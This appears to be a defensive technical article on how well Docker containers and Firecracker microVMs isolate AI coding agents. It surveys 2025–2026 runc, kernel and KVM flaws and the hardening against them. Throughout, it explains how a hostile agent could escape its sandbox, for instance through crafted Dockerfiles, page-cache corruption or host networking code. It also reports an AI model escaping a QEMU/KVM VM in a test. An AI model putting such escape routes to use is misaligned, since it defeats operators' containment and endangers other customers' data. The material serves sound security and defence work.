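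Coding agents often write Dockerfiles, the recipes Docker uses to build images. Docker runs a Dockerfile's commands in a build container, which has its own restrictions. But if the developer builds the agent's Dockerfile with the host's Docker daemon, the daemon, which runs as root outside the sandbox, processes the agent's instructions even if the agent never had access to the Docker socket.

In June 2026, Docker Engine 29.6.1 fixed a flaw in how its builder handled requests from a frontend, the component that translates build instructions for the builder. A Dockerfile can name an outside image as its frontend. According to Docker, a custom frontend could send a crafted request that turned off seccomp and AppArmor for the build container without the user's permission. The capability limits still applied.

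More such fixes followed in the same year. In July, version 29.6.2 fixed a build operation that an attacker could use to empty a `/tmp` directory. In September, version 29.8.2 stopped a build step from redirecting a clean-up operation to files outside the build's file system. In November, version 29.9.3 fixed a flaw that let a client with access to the builder's control interface change the attributes of host files, which could give programs on the host elevated privileges. These flaws had different preconditions, but an agent that only runs commands in a finished container cannot exploit any of them. They matter if the agent's output goes straight into a build on the developer's machine. Building inside the sandbox or on a dedicated machine avoids that exposure.

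### Flaws in runc

runc has a difficult job because it sets up a container with root's privileges while working on files that an attacker may have supplied. It may check that a path in the image is harmless and then open it, but if another process replaces the file with a symbolic link in between, runc opens whatever the link points to. A symbolic link is a file that redirects programs to another path. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which process gets there first.

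In 2019, runc's developers fixed a flaw (CVE-2019-5736) that let a process running as root in a container overwrite the runc program on the host. The attacker's code then ran as root on the host when someone next used runc. The attack needed an operator to start a malicious image or run a further command in a container that the attacker already controlled. An agent's software routinely runs further commands if it uses `docker exec` for each one in a container that stays open. The fix made runc run from a protected copy of itself.

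In a flaw from January 2024 (CVE-2024-21626), runc accidentally left a host directory open when it started the container's program. A container with a specially chosen working directory could use the open directory to reach the host's file system, without exploiting a race. A malicious image could set the working directory, as could anyone who could choose it for a `docker exec` command. runc 1.1.12 fixed the flaw.

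Three more flaws became public on 5 November 2025. In the advisory, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that all of them bypass runc's restrictions on writing to files in `/proc`. Some of these files control the host kernel itself, so an attacker who can write to them may be able to crash the machine or escape from the container completely. The flaws lay in different parts of runc, and the usual hardening measures helped against them to different degrees:

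| Flaw | Part of runc | User namespace or non-root user | AppArmor | SELinux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | Hiding sensitive files in `/proc` | Either stops it | Docker's default profile stops it | Doesn't help |
| CVE-2025-52565 | Setting up the container's console | Either stops it | The default profile doesn't help | The default policy should stop it |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Writing security labels and kernel settings | Rootless mode blocks most of it | Can't stop the full attack | Can't stop the full attack |

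CVE-2025-52881, in the last row, lets an attacker start a container without the right AppArmor or SELinux label, so neither system reliably protects against the other two flaws if the attacker combines them with this one. User namespaces are more reliable because they don't depend on a label. The files in `/proc` belong to the host's root user, so a remapped root user fails the ordinary permission check. Against CVE-2025-52881, the advisory recommends rootless mode, a stronger measure, because runc itself makes the misdirected write and so needs fewer privileges.

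All three attacks require a container with custom mount settings. Sarai concludes that they can't affect people who don't run untrusted images, but adds that Dockerfiles can contain such settings too. An agent in a running container can't choose the mounts Docker started it with, but it can write a Dockerfile with the settings the attacks require, which take effect if a developer builds it on the host.

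The fixes took more than 20 patches and arrived in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Software vendors had received a private warning on 16 October, and Docker (2025) released version 28.5.2 with the fixes on the day of the announcement. Users who updated promptly were vulnerable only briefly after the details became public.

The maintainers of runc had anticipated the attack on labels. CVE-2025-52881 is a more sophisticated variant of a 2019 flaw for which they had made only a limited fix, and they had discussed the remaining danger at conferences while working on a thorough one. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, consider all containers without a user namespace insecure, so they don't treat such bugs in those containers as security issues. Docker's containers have no user namespace by default, so by that standard they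 aren't a security boundary.

Docker's additional layers sometimes protect it from flaws in runc. *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes a June 2026 flaw in how runc prepares a container's `/dev` directory. A malicious image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create a few fixed symbolic links on the host. Docker was not vulnerable because it puts its own read-only layer over that part of the image. Podman, an alternative to Docker, doesn't add this layer, and neither does containerd when used without Docker. The advisory rates the severity at 3.3 out of 10. runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3 contain the fix.

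### Why namespaces can't contain a kernel fault

Even with a careful configuration and a patched runc, a container's isolation depends on the host kernel. For every process, the kernel keeps a record of its user ID, its capabilities and the namespaces it belongs to. When a program in a container tries to open a file, the kernel uses this record to look up the path in the process's mount namespace and check whether its user ID has permission. These records separate the container from the host, and they are all in the host kernel's memory.

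A program in a container can't normally write to the kernel memory that records its user, capabilities and namespaces. A kernel flaw can make this possible, for example when kernel code copies more data into a buffer than it can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. If an attacker can use such a flaw to change any part of kernel memory, they can edit these records to give their process root with every capability, or to place it in the host's mount namespace. The kernel then grants the process's requests because its checks rely on the altered records. In a microVM, the guest kernel's records describe only the guest, and the host's records are outside the memory the guest can address.

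Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. When the kernel split large IPv6 packets into fragments, a missing check let it write past the end of a buffer. An attacker could use this to read and write arbitrary kernel memory. Red Hat says a user inside a container could then overwrite their own credentials, bypass SELinux and gain root on the host. SELinux is part of the same kernel, so it couldn't serve as an independent barrier.

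The attacker must also be able to create network namespaces. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, ordinary users can do this by default because they can create a user namespace first. Docker's default seccomp filter refuses requests for new namespaces, so it should block the known route from a Docker container. Turning the filter off removes this protection.

### One page cache for every container

Some kernel flaws let an attacker harm other containers without changing any of these records. The host's page cache holds one copy of each file, so containers started from the same image normally share the cached copies of its programs and libraries.

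Sharing is safe as long as the kernel controls every write. If an agent edits a program from the image, the kernel first copies the file into that container's writable layer, and the other nineteen containers still see the original. A flaw that lets an agent change the cached copy directly bypasses this step. Suppose two customers' agents run in containers from the same image, and one agent alters the cached copy of `git`. The next time the other agent uses `git`, it runs the altered program, which can access the second customer's source code and tokens. The file on disk hasn't changed, so the alteration disappears when the kernel drops the cached data or the machine restarts.

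Linux had flaws of this kind long before coding agents. Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), disclosed in 2016, was a race condition in memory management that let users change files they were only allowed to read. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), disclosed in 2022, had much the same effect through a flaw in pipes, which pass data from one program to another. Both flaws were in kernel functions that nearly every program uses.

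### Copy Fail and its successors

The problem recurred in April 2026 with Copy Fail, the flaw in the kernel's encryption sockets. According to Docker, it affected unpatched kernels shipped since 2017, and an attacker needed only the capabilities of a default container. The attacker's changes to a cached file were visible to the host and every other container using that file.

Docker lists root inside the attacker's own container as one possible result of Copy Fail. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, reports that the flaw also gave its discoverers root on the host from a container under Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. Kubernetes configures containers differently from Docker, so the demonstration doesn't prove that every Docker host was vulnerable to the full attack. But the essential step, changing the shared cache, worked under Docker's default settings.

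Dirty Frag followed on 7 May. It consists of two flaws that also let users write to the page cache. CVE-2026-43284 is in the kernel's support for IPsec, which encrypts network connections and is common in VPNs. CVE-2026-43500 is in RxRPC, a protocol for the AFS network file system. Red Hat (2026) reports that an attacker could use either flaw on its own. Exploiting the IPsec flaw requires a system that lets ordinary users create user namespaces, while the RxRPC flaw affects distributions that include the protocol, such as Ubuntu.

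Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), a flaw in the part of the IPsec code that sends encrypted data over TCP, became public six days later. Canonical's *Fragnesia Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) warns that it might also help an attacker escape a container, although nobody had published an exploit that did so. AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026) explains that Amazon Linux wasn't affected because it doesn't include the module used in the published attack.

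| Flaw and date of disclosure | Component | Reachable from a default Docker container? | What an attacker gains | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), 29 April | Encryption sockets | Yes, before Docker Engine 29.4.3 | Root on the host from a container, shown on Kubernetes | Kernel update; Docker 29.4.3 blocks the sockets on most hosts |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284), 7 May | IPsec | Not by the known route | Root for a local user | Kernel update, or blocking the IPsec modules |
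| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43500), 7 May | RxRPC | Possibly, if the host supports RxRPC | Root for a local user | Kernel update, or blocking the RxRPC module |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), 13 May | IPsec over TCP | Not by the known route | Root for a local user; escape possible but not shown | Kernel update, or blocking the IPsec modules |
| IPv6 flaw (CVE-2026-53362), 1 July | IPv6 fragmentation | Not by the known route | Root on the host from a container, according to Red Hat | Kernel update |

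The answers "not by the known route" follow from Docker's defaults. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists CAP_NET_ADMIN, user namespaces and direct access to sockets as the routes to Dirty Frag. A default container lacks CAP_NET_ADMIN, and the filter stops its programs from creating namespaces. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) says that turning off user namespaces for ordinary users also protects against Fragnesia, which suggests that Fragnesia depends on them too. Someone may still find another route to the faulty code.

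It is less clear whether an attacker could exploit the RxRPC flaw from inside a container. The attack doesn't require creating a namespace, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300*. In May 2026 Docker's filter blocked only two types of socket, and RxRPC wasn't one of them. A container on an Ubuntu host may therefore have been able to open an RxRPC socket, though the filter could have blocked another system call that an attack needs.

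Another flaw, DirtyClone (CVE-2026-43503), affects the same components as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Stanescu (2026) reports in *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* that the first Ubuntu fixes came out on 2 June, more than three weeks before the security company JFrog published its research. According to Linuxiac's *Canonical Confirms Ubuntu Fixes for DirtyClone Linux Kernel Flaw*, Canonical again considers a container escape possible but knows of no published exploit for one.

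Sources use these names inconsistently. Red Hat also calls Dirty Frag "Copy Fail 2", the University of Cologne uses that name only for the RxRPC flaw, and a heading in AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists Copy Fail's CVE number under Dirty Frag. An operator checking whether a kernel update covers a flaw should go by the CVE number.

The official ratings can also mislead someone who runs agents. Red Hat rates the Dirty Frag flaws and the IPv6 flaw as Important, one level below Critical, and Canonical gives Fragnesia a score of 7.8 out of 10. Such ratings take into account that the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, which is a real obstacle on most servers. But a coding agent's sandbox exists to run unchecked programs, so an attacker who gets an instruction or a package to the agent has already overcome that obstacle.

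### How much hardening can do

Most ways out of a container depend on something a careful operator can avoid, such as a dangerous option, an untrusted image or the freedom to create namespaces. Remapping user IDs would alone have stopped two of the three runc flaws of November 2025. Docker's default restrictions block the known routes to three of the five kernel flaws in the table. An operator can also drop the remaining capabilities, run the agent as an ordinary user and permit fewer system calls. Prompt updates shorten the time during which attackers can exploit a known flaw.

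Copy Fail is the hardest test for this defence because it didn't depend on anything a careful operator avoids. Dropping every capability wouldn't have stopped the attack, since it used none. Remapping user IDs wouldn't have helped either, because an ordinary user could carry out the attack as well as root, and a remapped process can still open a socket. A stricter seccomp filter could have closed the direct route if the operator had blocked encryption sockets before anyone knew of the flaw. Moby's withdrawn attempt to limit containers to a few common socket types would probably have blocked these sockets years earlier, though attackers could still have got round it with 32-bit calls.

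This supports the case for stricter filters but also shows their limit. An operator can block encryption sockets and RxRPC with little loss of functionality, but not pipes or ordinary memory management, where Dirty Pipe and Dirty COW were found, because a coding agent's shell and compiler need both. Even with a strict filter, isolation depends on the kernel code that remains reachable having no exploitable flaws.

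User namespaces protect the host from several mistakes in runc, but a process that creates one becomes root within it and can reach kernel code that it otherwise couldn't, including the code behind three of the five flaws in the table. Red Hat therefore suggested turning user namespaces off on the whole host until administrators could install the kernel updates. This breaks rootless containers and also Docker's remapping, because the setting applies to root as well. A less drastic solution for containers is to have Docker start the container in a user namespace and use the seccomp filter to stop the agent's programs from creating more.

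A coding agent that tests web pages needs a browser, and browsers such as Chromium create user namespaces for their own sandbox. If the container's filter blocks this, the developer has to either relax the filter or run the browser without its sandbox. Both options reduce protection, and a developer in a hurry may turn the whole filter off.

Operators can't patch a flaw until a fix is available. For several days after Copy Fail's exploit became public, the quickest protection available was an update to Docker itself. A Docker post dated 27 May, four weeks after the disclosure, still listed Ubuntu as lacking a kernel fix. Canonical had issued a stopgap that disabled the affected module, and its *Copy Fail vulnerability fixes available* reports that it has since released the kernel fixes. For Dirty Frag, AWS planned to release updated system images for its container services by 19 May, twelve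 days after the disclosure.

Operators can use that time to block the faulty kernel modules, as the vendors advised for most of these flaws. This takes minutes and disrupts little on a machine that doesn't use IPsec or AFS. Blocking a module only works if the faulty code is in a separate module, and the IPv6 flaw was in code that a host with IPv6 needs for normal networking. Operators who run agents for people who don't trust each other can also give each person a separate host, so that a corrupted page cache affects only that person's containers.

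After a new kernel is installed, the old one keeps running until the machine restarts. Ubuntu can install security updates automatically within a day, but Canonical notes that someone still has to reboot. Rebooting a container host stops every agent on it and ends whatever they were building or testing. If the operator waits for the agents to finish, they all keep running on the vulnerable kernel until then.

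## Flaws that cross the Firecracker boundary

Operators who run agents in Firecracker also have to restart their hosts for kernel fixes. KVM, the TAP driver and the file-system code behind the disk images are part of the host kernel. An agent in a microVM can't call this code directly, but it still handles data the agent chose.

An attacker with root in a guest can try to take over the Firecracker process, which the jailer is meant to confine. They can also attack the host kernel through KVM or the network code, where the jailer protects much less. Researchers published flaws of both kinds in 2026, and the most serious ones were in the host kernel.

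### A flaw in Firecracker's PCI code

CVE-2026-5747, which AWS published on 7 April 2026, was a flaw in Firecracker's own code for presenting virtio devices over PCI. Firecracker accepted changes to a queue's settings after the device was in use, and such a change could make Firecracker write outside the intended memory. An attacker with root in the guest could crash the Firecracker process or possibly run code in it.

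AWS adds that running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, which it doesn't define, or particular snapshot settings. The minimal guest kernel lacks features that coding agents use, so their operators often have reason to supply their own. The custom kernel requirement may therefore protect these operators less than it protects a service like Lambda.

A default microVM wasn't vulnerable, because PCI is optional and the older method, MMIO, didn't have the flaw. The flaw affected every release with PCI support until the fixes in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Operators who couldn't update could turn PCI off, but this slowed disks and networking and meant they couldn't attach devices to a running microVM.

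Rust doesn't rule out this kind of memory error, because a VMM has to access guest memory directly and the compiler can't check every such access. Anthropic reported this flaw to AWS.

The jailer would have made a large difference here, since it exists to confine an attacker who has taken over the Firecracker process.

### A flaw in the jailer

The jailer also had a flaw in January. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes how a user could, under certain circumstances, use a symbolic link to overwrite any file on the host. The jailer starts as root and puts files into the microVM's directory, so if someone else can place a link there, a write with root's privileges may land elsewhere on the host. runc has had similar flaws involving links.

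An agent inside a microVM can't reach the jailer's directory, because the guest can't access the host's files. The attacker needs an account or a program on the host, such as an agent running there without a sandbox. AWS considered its own services safe because they restrict access to the host and the directory.

Firecracker 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 contain the fix. For anyone who couldn't update, AWS recommended giving a trusted user ownership of the directory and denying everyone else access. This restriction has no drawbacks and is sensible after the update too.

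### ITScape and interrupts on Arm

Firecracker leaves some device emulation to KVM, which does it in the host kernel because that is faster. On Arm processors, this can include the Interrupt Translation Service (ITS). Devices use interrupts to signal a processor, and the ITS determines which interrupt a device's message stands for and which processor should receive it.

ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) is a race condition in KVM's emulation of the ITS. According to the discoverer's summary, *ITScape*, an attacker acting only inside the guest can exploit it to run commands with the host kernel's privileges. The summary says the more common escapes through QEMU give the attacker only the privileges of the QEMU process. It also describes ITScape as the first published research on an escape from KVM on 64-bit Arm.

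Hyunwoo Kim, who reported the flaw, has published a working demonstration. According to VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability*, Arm hosts with untrusted guests are most at risk. A host that runs coding agents for several customers fits that description if it has Arm processors, such as AWS's Graviton.

KVM creates a virtual ITS only when the VMM requests one, so a guest without an ITS can't reach the faulty code. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes on these grounds. The argument is sound, but an operator has to check whether each version of the VMM requests an ITS. A VMM that gains PCI support has a reason to add one, because PCI devices normally send the kind of interrupt that the ITS handles.

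### Nested virtualization and KVM's page tables

Three other KVM flaws of 2026 affect x86 processors, the Intel and AMD chips in most servers, and all three depend on nested virtualization.

Older processors could use only one set of page tables at a time, so KVM had to use software to merge the guest's tables with its own into a "shadow" table. KVM still contains the code for this, called the shadow memory-management unit (MMU). In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says most deployments now skip it entirely.

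KVM uses the shadow code again for nested virtualization. When a guest runs its own virtual machine, an address used by a program in the inner machine must be translated three times, first to the inner machine's memory, then to the outer guest's and finally to the host's. The processor can perform only two translations, so KVM merges the last two in software.

Kim also found Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a mistake in how KVM reuses these merged tables. KVM checked that an existing table covered the right memory but not that it had been built for the same role, and it could keep using a table after freeing it. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a one-line fix adds the missing check. The flaw had been in Linux since version 2.6.36, released in 2010, and became public on 7 July 2026. A demonstration exploit was available, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison's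 *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known real attacks.

Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) is another flaw in the shadow code. GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM Flaw Could Let Privileged L1 Guest Code Escape* describes a public demonstration that created a root-owned file on the host, so the flaw allows more than a crash.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-99312, became public in November and affects only AMD processors. KVM could keep using a page table for an inner machine after releasing the memory that held it. An attacker with root in the outer guest could then read and write the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory on AMD* (2026) reports that researchers read 127 GB of memory on a host owned by the cloud provider DigitalOcean. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* adds that they made a controlled write of 32 bytes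 and had reported the flaw through DigitalOcean's reward program. The flaw came from an incomplete repair of an earlier one in 2022.

For a Firecracker operator, the risk from these flaws depends on which machine does the nesting. On a physical server, the agent's microVM is the outer guest. An agent with root in that microVM could reach the faulty code if the host allowed nesting and the microVM's virtual processor offered virtualization features. Few coding agents need to start virtual machines, although one that tests Android apps might need an emulator. If the agent doesn't need nesting, the operator can turn it off in KVM's settings on the host, which blocks the known route to all three flaws. Docker can run inside a microVM without nesting.

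On a rented virtual server, the server is the outer guest and the agent's microVM is the inner one. The demonstrated attacks start from root in the outer guest, so an agent would normally have to escape from Firecracker first. The provider's hypervisor would then be the only remaining boundary. But if that hypervisor is KVM, the nested virtualization that Firecracker needs there also makes these flaws reachable, so the outer boundary is weaker than it would be around a server that can't run virtual machines.

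### PwnEscape and the packet path

The only published escape of 2026 that ended with an attacker's code running as root outside a Firecracker microVM used PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code rather than in Firecracker or KVM. The CVE number looks like a placeholder but is genuine. It appears in AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) and in the Linux kernel team's record, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) reproduces.

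Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw through a challenge run by the cloud company Vercel, which offered up to $1 million in total for ways to escape its sandbox. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, that sandbox uses Firecracker on physical servers rented from AWS. The first reports, including one by Vercel's chief executive, described the flaw as being in KVM, so an operator who looked only for a KVM fix would have missed the right one.

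The host kernel calculated a checksum for a guest without checking that the position the guest gave for the result lay outside the packet's IPv4 header. The result could overwrite a header that the kernel had already checked, causing later code to misjudge the header's length and go beyond the packet's data. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that each packet could disclose about 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory. AlmaLinux also lists a host crash and code execution as root on the host as effects.

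Vercel confirmed a leak of host memory on its production machines, but the researchers took over a whole host only in their own laboratory, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. Clubic found no public evidence of malicious use. The reward notice that circulated in early October described the ability to read and change other customers' data, which is more than Vercel later confirmed for its own machines.

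iTnews reported that the researchers then built an escape from Firecracker 1.16.1. The escape made the Firecracker process run a function of their choice with root privileges, and the guest kept working afterwards. They had started Firecracker as root without the jailer, a setup AWS does not intend for production.

This attack would have gained much less under the jailer, but it's less clear that the jailer would stop a more determined attacker. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that the researchers said they could write selected pieces of host kernel memory. An attacker who can do that reliably may be able to change the records that the jailer's restrictions depend on. Nobody has publicly shown this against a jailed Firecracker process, so we don't know how much harder the jailer makes an attack.

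AWS said on 15 October that EC2, Lambda and Fargate weren't affected. Lambda runs on Firecracker, so using Firecracker doesn't by itself make a platform vulnerable. But the statement doesn't cover customers who run Firecracker on a rented physical server with their own host kernel. Those customers had to update the host kernel and reboot, and no change inside a guest could protect them.

The Linux kernel team scored PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs no special privileges. Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it 8.8 because they expect an attacker to need some privileges inside the guest. This difference has no practical effect for most coding agents, because they already have root in the guest.

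A microVM without a network interface can't send packets to the host's IPv4 code, so an agent that communicates only over vsock can't reach the flaw. In this unusual case, removing the network protects the host kernel as well as the agent's data.

### Which guests are exposed

A "default guest" in the table is a microVM with MMIO devices and one TAP interface, on a host that doesn't yet have the fix.

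| Flaw | Component | What the attacker needs | Is a default guest exposed? | What the jailer changes | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker's PCI code | Root in the guest, PCI turned on; more for running code | No | Confines an attacker who takes over the process | Firecracker 1.14.4 or 1.15.1 |
| CVE-2026-1386 | The jailer | Access to the jailer's directory on the host | No | The flaw exists only where operators use it | Firecracker 1.13.2 or 1.14.1 |
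| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | KVM's interrupt code on Arm | Control of a guest with a virtual ITS | Only on Arm, if Firecracker provides an ITS | Little | Host kernel update |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | KVM's shadow MMU on x86 | Root in a guest that can use nesting | Only if the host and the virtual processor allow nesting | Little | Host kernel update, or turning nesting off |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | KVM's shadow MMU on x86 | The same | The same | Little | The same |
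| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM's nesting code on AMD | The same | The same, on AMD only | Little | Linux 7.3.5, 6.18.64 or 6.12.118, or turning nesting off |
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | Host IPv4 code, reached through the TAP device | Control of a guest with a network interface | Yes | Limits the published attack; may not stop others | Linux 7.2.11, 6.18.57, 6.12.113 and other updated versions |

A distribution may add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the version number in the table. The University of Michigan therefore advises administrators to read the kernel package's changelog instead of relying on the version number.

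Some host kernel flaws that let a guest attack its host may be out of a Firecracker guest's reach. Vghost (CVE-2026-74580) is in vhost, a part of the host kernel that can process a guest's virtio queues in place of the VMM. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in one configuration a guest could use it to write to the host's memory and take over the VMM. Firecracker processes its network and vsock queues in its own process, so a guest that has only these devices and ordinary disks shouldn't reach vhost. The flaw also lets an ordinary user on the host become root, which could help an attacker who has already taken over a VMM, if the jail leaves vhost accessible.

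Other flaws affect KVM features that Firecracker normally uses. AWS's *ALAS2023 2026 2058* lists CVE-2026-63806, a flaw in the KVM feature that recognizes a guest's write to a device address and notifies the VMM. A guest could trigger a check in this feature that makes the host kernel stop with an error. Firecracker relies on the feature for its virtio devices, but a Firecracker guest may not be able to meet the exact condition that triggers the check.

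A guest may also be able to crash the host through an ordinary network connection. NoisyTCP (CVE-2026-99288), published in November, is a race condition in the kernel's TCP code. Anyone who can connect to a listening TCP port on a vulnerable machine may be able to crash the machine without logging in, if it spreads incoming packets over several processors. TecAdmin found no sign that the flaw allows an attacker to run code. A guest kernel doesn't keep an agent from reaching such a port, but a firewall rule can, as with other services on the host.

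A host crash ends every microVM on the machine, though it doesn't expose anyone's files. If a thousand agents share one host, a single hostile guest that crashes it could destroy all their unfinished jobs.

### How much of the host kernel runs

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) compared Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker by counting how much host kernel code ran while a program worked inside each one. They wanted to know how much of the host kernel each design still used after moving many kernel functions elsewhere.

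Their result complicates a simple argument for microVMs. Both Firecracker and gVisor caused substantially more host kernel code to run than ordinary Linux processes did, so moving work into a guest kernel or a substitute for one had not made the host kernel's part small. gVisor and containers used largely the same host kernel code, though not equally often.

The result makes sense because a microVM's disk and network requests still use the host's file-system and routing code, as well as KVM and the TAP driver.

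Williams and colleagues, whose study the Firecracker paper cites, found that the host kernel ran fewer distinct functions for programs in virtual machines. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because function counts and line counts can change differently, and the outcome also depends on the VMM and the test programs. Given both results, it is unsafe to claim that a microVM always causes less host code to run.

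The amount of code that runs in a test also doesn't measure the attack surface, because tests run ordinary programs, while an attacker looks for code those programs never use. Suppose a test program in a container runs 1,000 kernel functions but could reach 5,000. In a microVM, the same program might cause 1,200 to run but could reach only 1,500. The container would look better in the test, although an attacker there would have more than three times as much code to search for a flaw.

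The 2026 flaws show how large the gap can be between the code a test exercises and the code an attacker can reach. A test of everyday software in a container would hardly have touched the encryption sockets behind Copy Fail, yet any program in the container could open one. Measuring an ordinary microVM guest would likewise miss the code behind Januscape, because such a guest doesn't use the shadow MMU, but on some hosts a hostile guest could reach that code by starting its own virtual machine.

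A count also leaves out how much control an attacker has over the code that runs. The same file-system function may run for a container's file and for a microVM's disk image, but only an attacker in the container can trigger a flaw that depends on an unusual file name or the timing of a rename.

Giving the guest less control isn't always enough, however. The PwnEscape flaw was in code that handles everyday traffic, and the guest needed to control only a small piece of data in front of a packet. Measuring which code runs would have included that code, but could not have shown that the kernel trusted the guest's data too much.

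The study therefore shows that a Firecracker host still depends on a lot of kernel code, but it does not show that a container is equally safe. It dates from 2020, before Firecracker gained PCI support and several more devices.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Researchers can now find flaws at this boundary quickly and cheaply. Clubic reports that pwn.ai discovered PwnEscape in three days with an automated system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and spent less than $700 on the model. People directed the search and checked the results, and that figure excludes their time and expertise. Cybernews reports that Adel Ka, who leads a security team at the AI company Perplexity, said he rediscovered the flaw in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's reward notice. His AI assistant started from a one-word hint, "VirtIO".

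In an August 2026 test by Trail of Bits, an AI model escaped from a QEMU/KVM virtual machine. It didn't escape from Firecracker, but it did crash the host.

Old code is a promising target for such searches. Januscape was in Linux for 16 years, and Gerke traces PwnEscape back to version 2.6.27, from 2008. Krell expects more flaws that are 10 or 15 years old to surface within 12 to 18 months, as automated analysis reaches code that nobody has reviewed since it was written. He works for a security company, but three KVM flaws in nested virtualization within one year fit his prediction. Researchers also have a financial incentive to look for escapes. Google's program for KVM flaws paid $250,000 for Januscape, and Vercel paid $50,000 for PwnEscape. A year with many published escapes may therefore reflect more searching as well as weaker code.

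Operators had little time to react to PwnEscape. The kernel's network developers accepted the fix on 8 October, and it entered the main kernel, where anyone could read it, on 14 October, one day before the CVE record appeared. AlmaLinux had fixed kernels available for testing on 16 October, and Debian released its own soon after. SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of their fixed kernels at the end of the month, according to iTnews.

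The hosting company Netcup began restarting its hosts to install the fix. Hetzner, another hosting company, first added temporary protection with eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Such a filter avoids restarting the guests, but it covers only the attacks its developers anticipated.

The restart is less destructive with Firecracker than with Docker. An operator can save each microVM in a snapshot, restart the host with the new kernel and then resume the agents. The snapshot still contains the old guest kernel, but that doesn't matter for a flaw like PwnEscape, which is in the host kernel. The operator should first test that a snapshot resumes correctly under the new host kernel. A half-finished build can continue after the restart, though connections to other machines may have timed out.

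Fixing PwnEscape may require more than one such restart. The October fix checks the checksum's position just before the kernel writes it. Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the fix, called it an additional safeguard, and according to the kernel's record, packets that fail this check shouldn't reach the IPv4 code at all. A more complete check at the point where packets enter the host was still in preparation.

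## Shared processors, memory and disks: side channels and exhaustion

Even fully patched sandboxes on one machine share its processors, memory and disks. An agent that hasn't taken over the host may still be able to learn another sandbox's secrets from how this hardware behaves, or slow that sandbox down by using too much of it.

### Reading a neighbour's data from timing

Suppose two sandboxes take turns on one processor core, and one runs a program that encrypts data. The core has a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A hostile program in the other sandbox fills the cache with its own data, waits a turn, then times how long it takes to read that data again. The attacker can tell from the slow reads which parts of the cache the encryption program used. If the encryption program reads a table at positions that depend on its secret key, the pattern reveals something about the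 key, and with enough repetitions the attacker may work out all of it.

The attacker in this side channel reads only its own memory, so namespaces and KVM's page tables, which restrict what it can access, don't stop it. Giving each guest its own kernel doesn't help by itself either, because programs in both guests run directly on the same core.

Since 2018, researchers have found stronger attacks that exploit speculation. A modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the data remain in the cache. Weissman and colleagues identify two kinds of attack that remain a concern between microVMs. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) picks up data from small buffers inside the core, whichever program the data belongs to. Spectre attacks manipulate the processor's predictions about another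 program so that the victim's code leaves traces of its secrets.

Some side channels reveal only what a neighbouring workload is doing. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) describes a neural network that recognized which Docker image was running inside a Firecracker microVM from changes in the processor's frequency. An attacker could use this to learn when a worthwhile target is on the machine.

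How much side channels matter depends on who shares the machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of sandboxes for AI-written code, leaves out processor side channels because it assumes a single operator with no other customers on the hardware. That assumption is reasonable for a developer running agents on a laptop, but not for a platform whose customers don't trust each other.

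### Firecracker's advice for the host

Firecracker's production guide strongly recommends several settings for hosts that serve more than one customer. Most of them also help containers:

| Measure | Reason | Does it help containers? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-threading off | It lets two threads run on one core at the same time and share its caches and buffers | Yes |
| Merging of identical memory pages off | Writing to a merged page takes longer, so a guest can test whether a neighbour holds the same data | Rarely, since ordinary programs don't offer their memory for merging |
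| Swap off or secured | The host may otherwise write a guest's secrets to disk, where they can outlast the guest | Yes |
| No files shared between guests | The time a read takes can show whether a neighbour recently used that part of the file | Yes, but containers from one image normally share its files |
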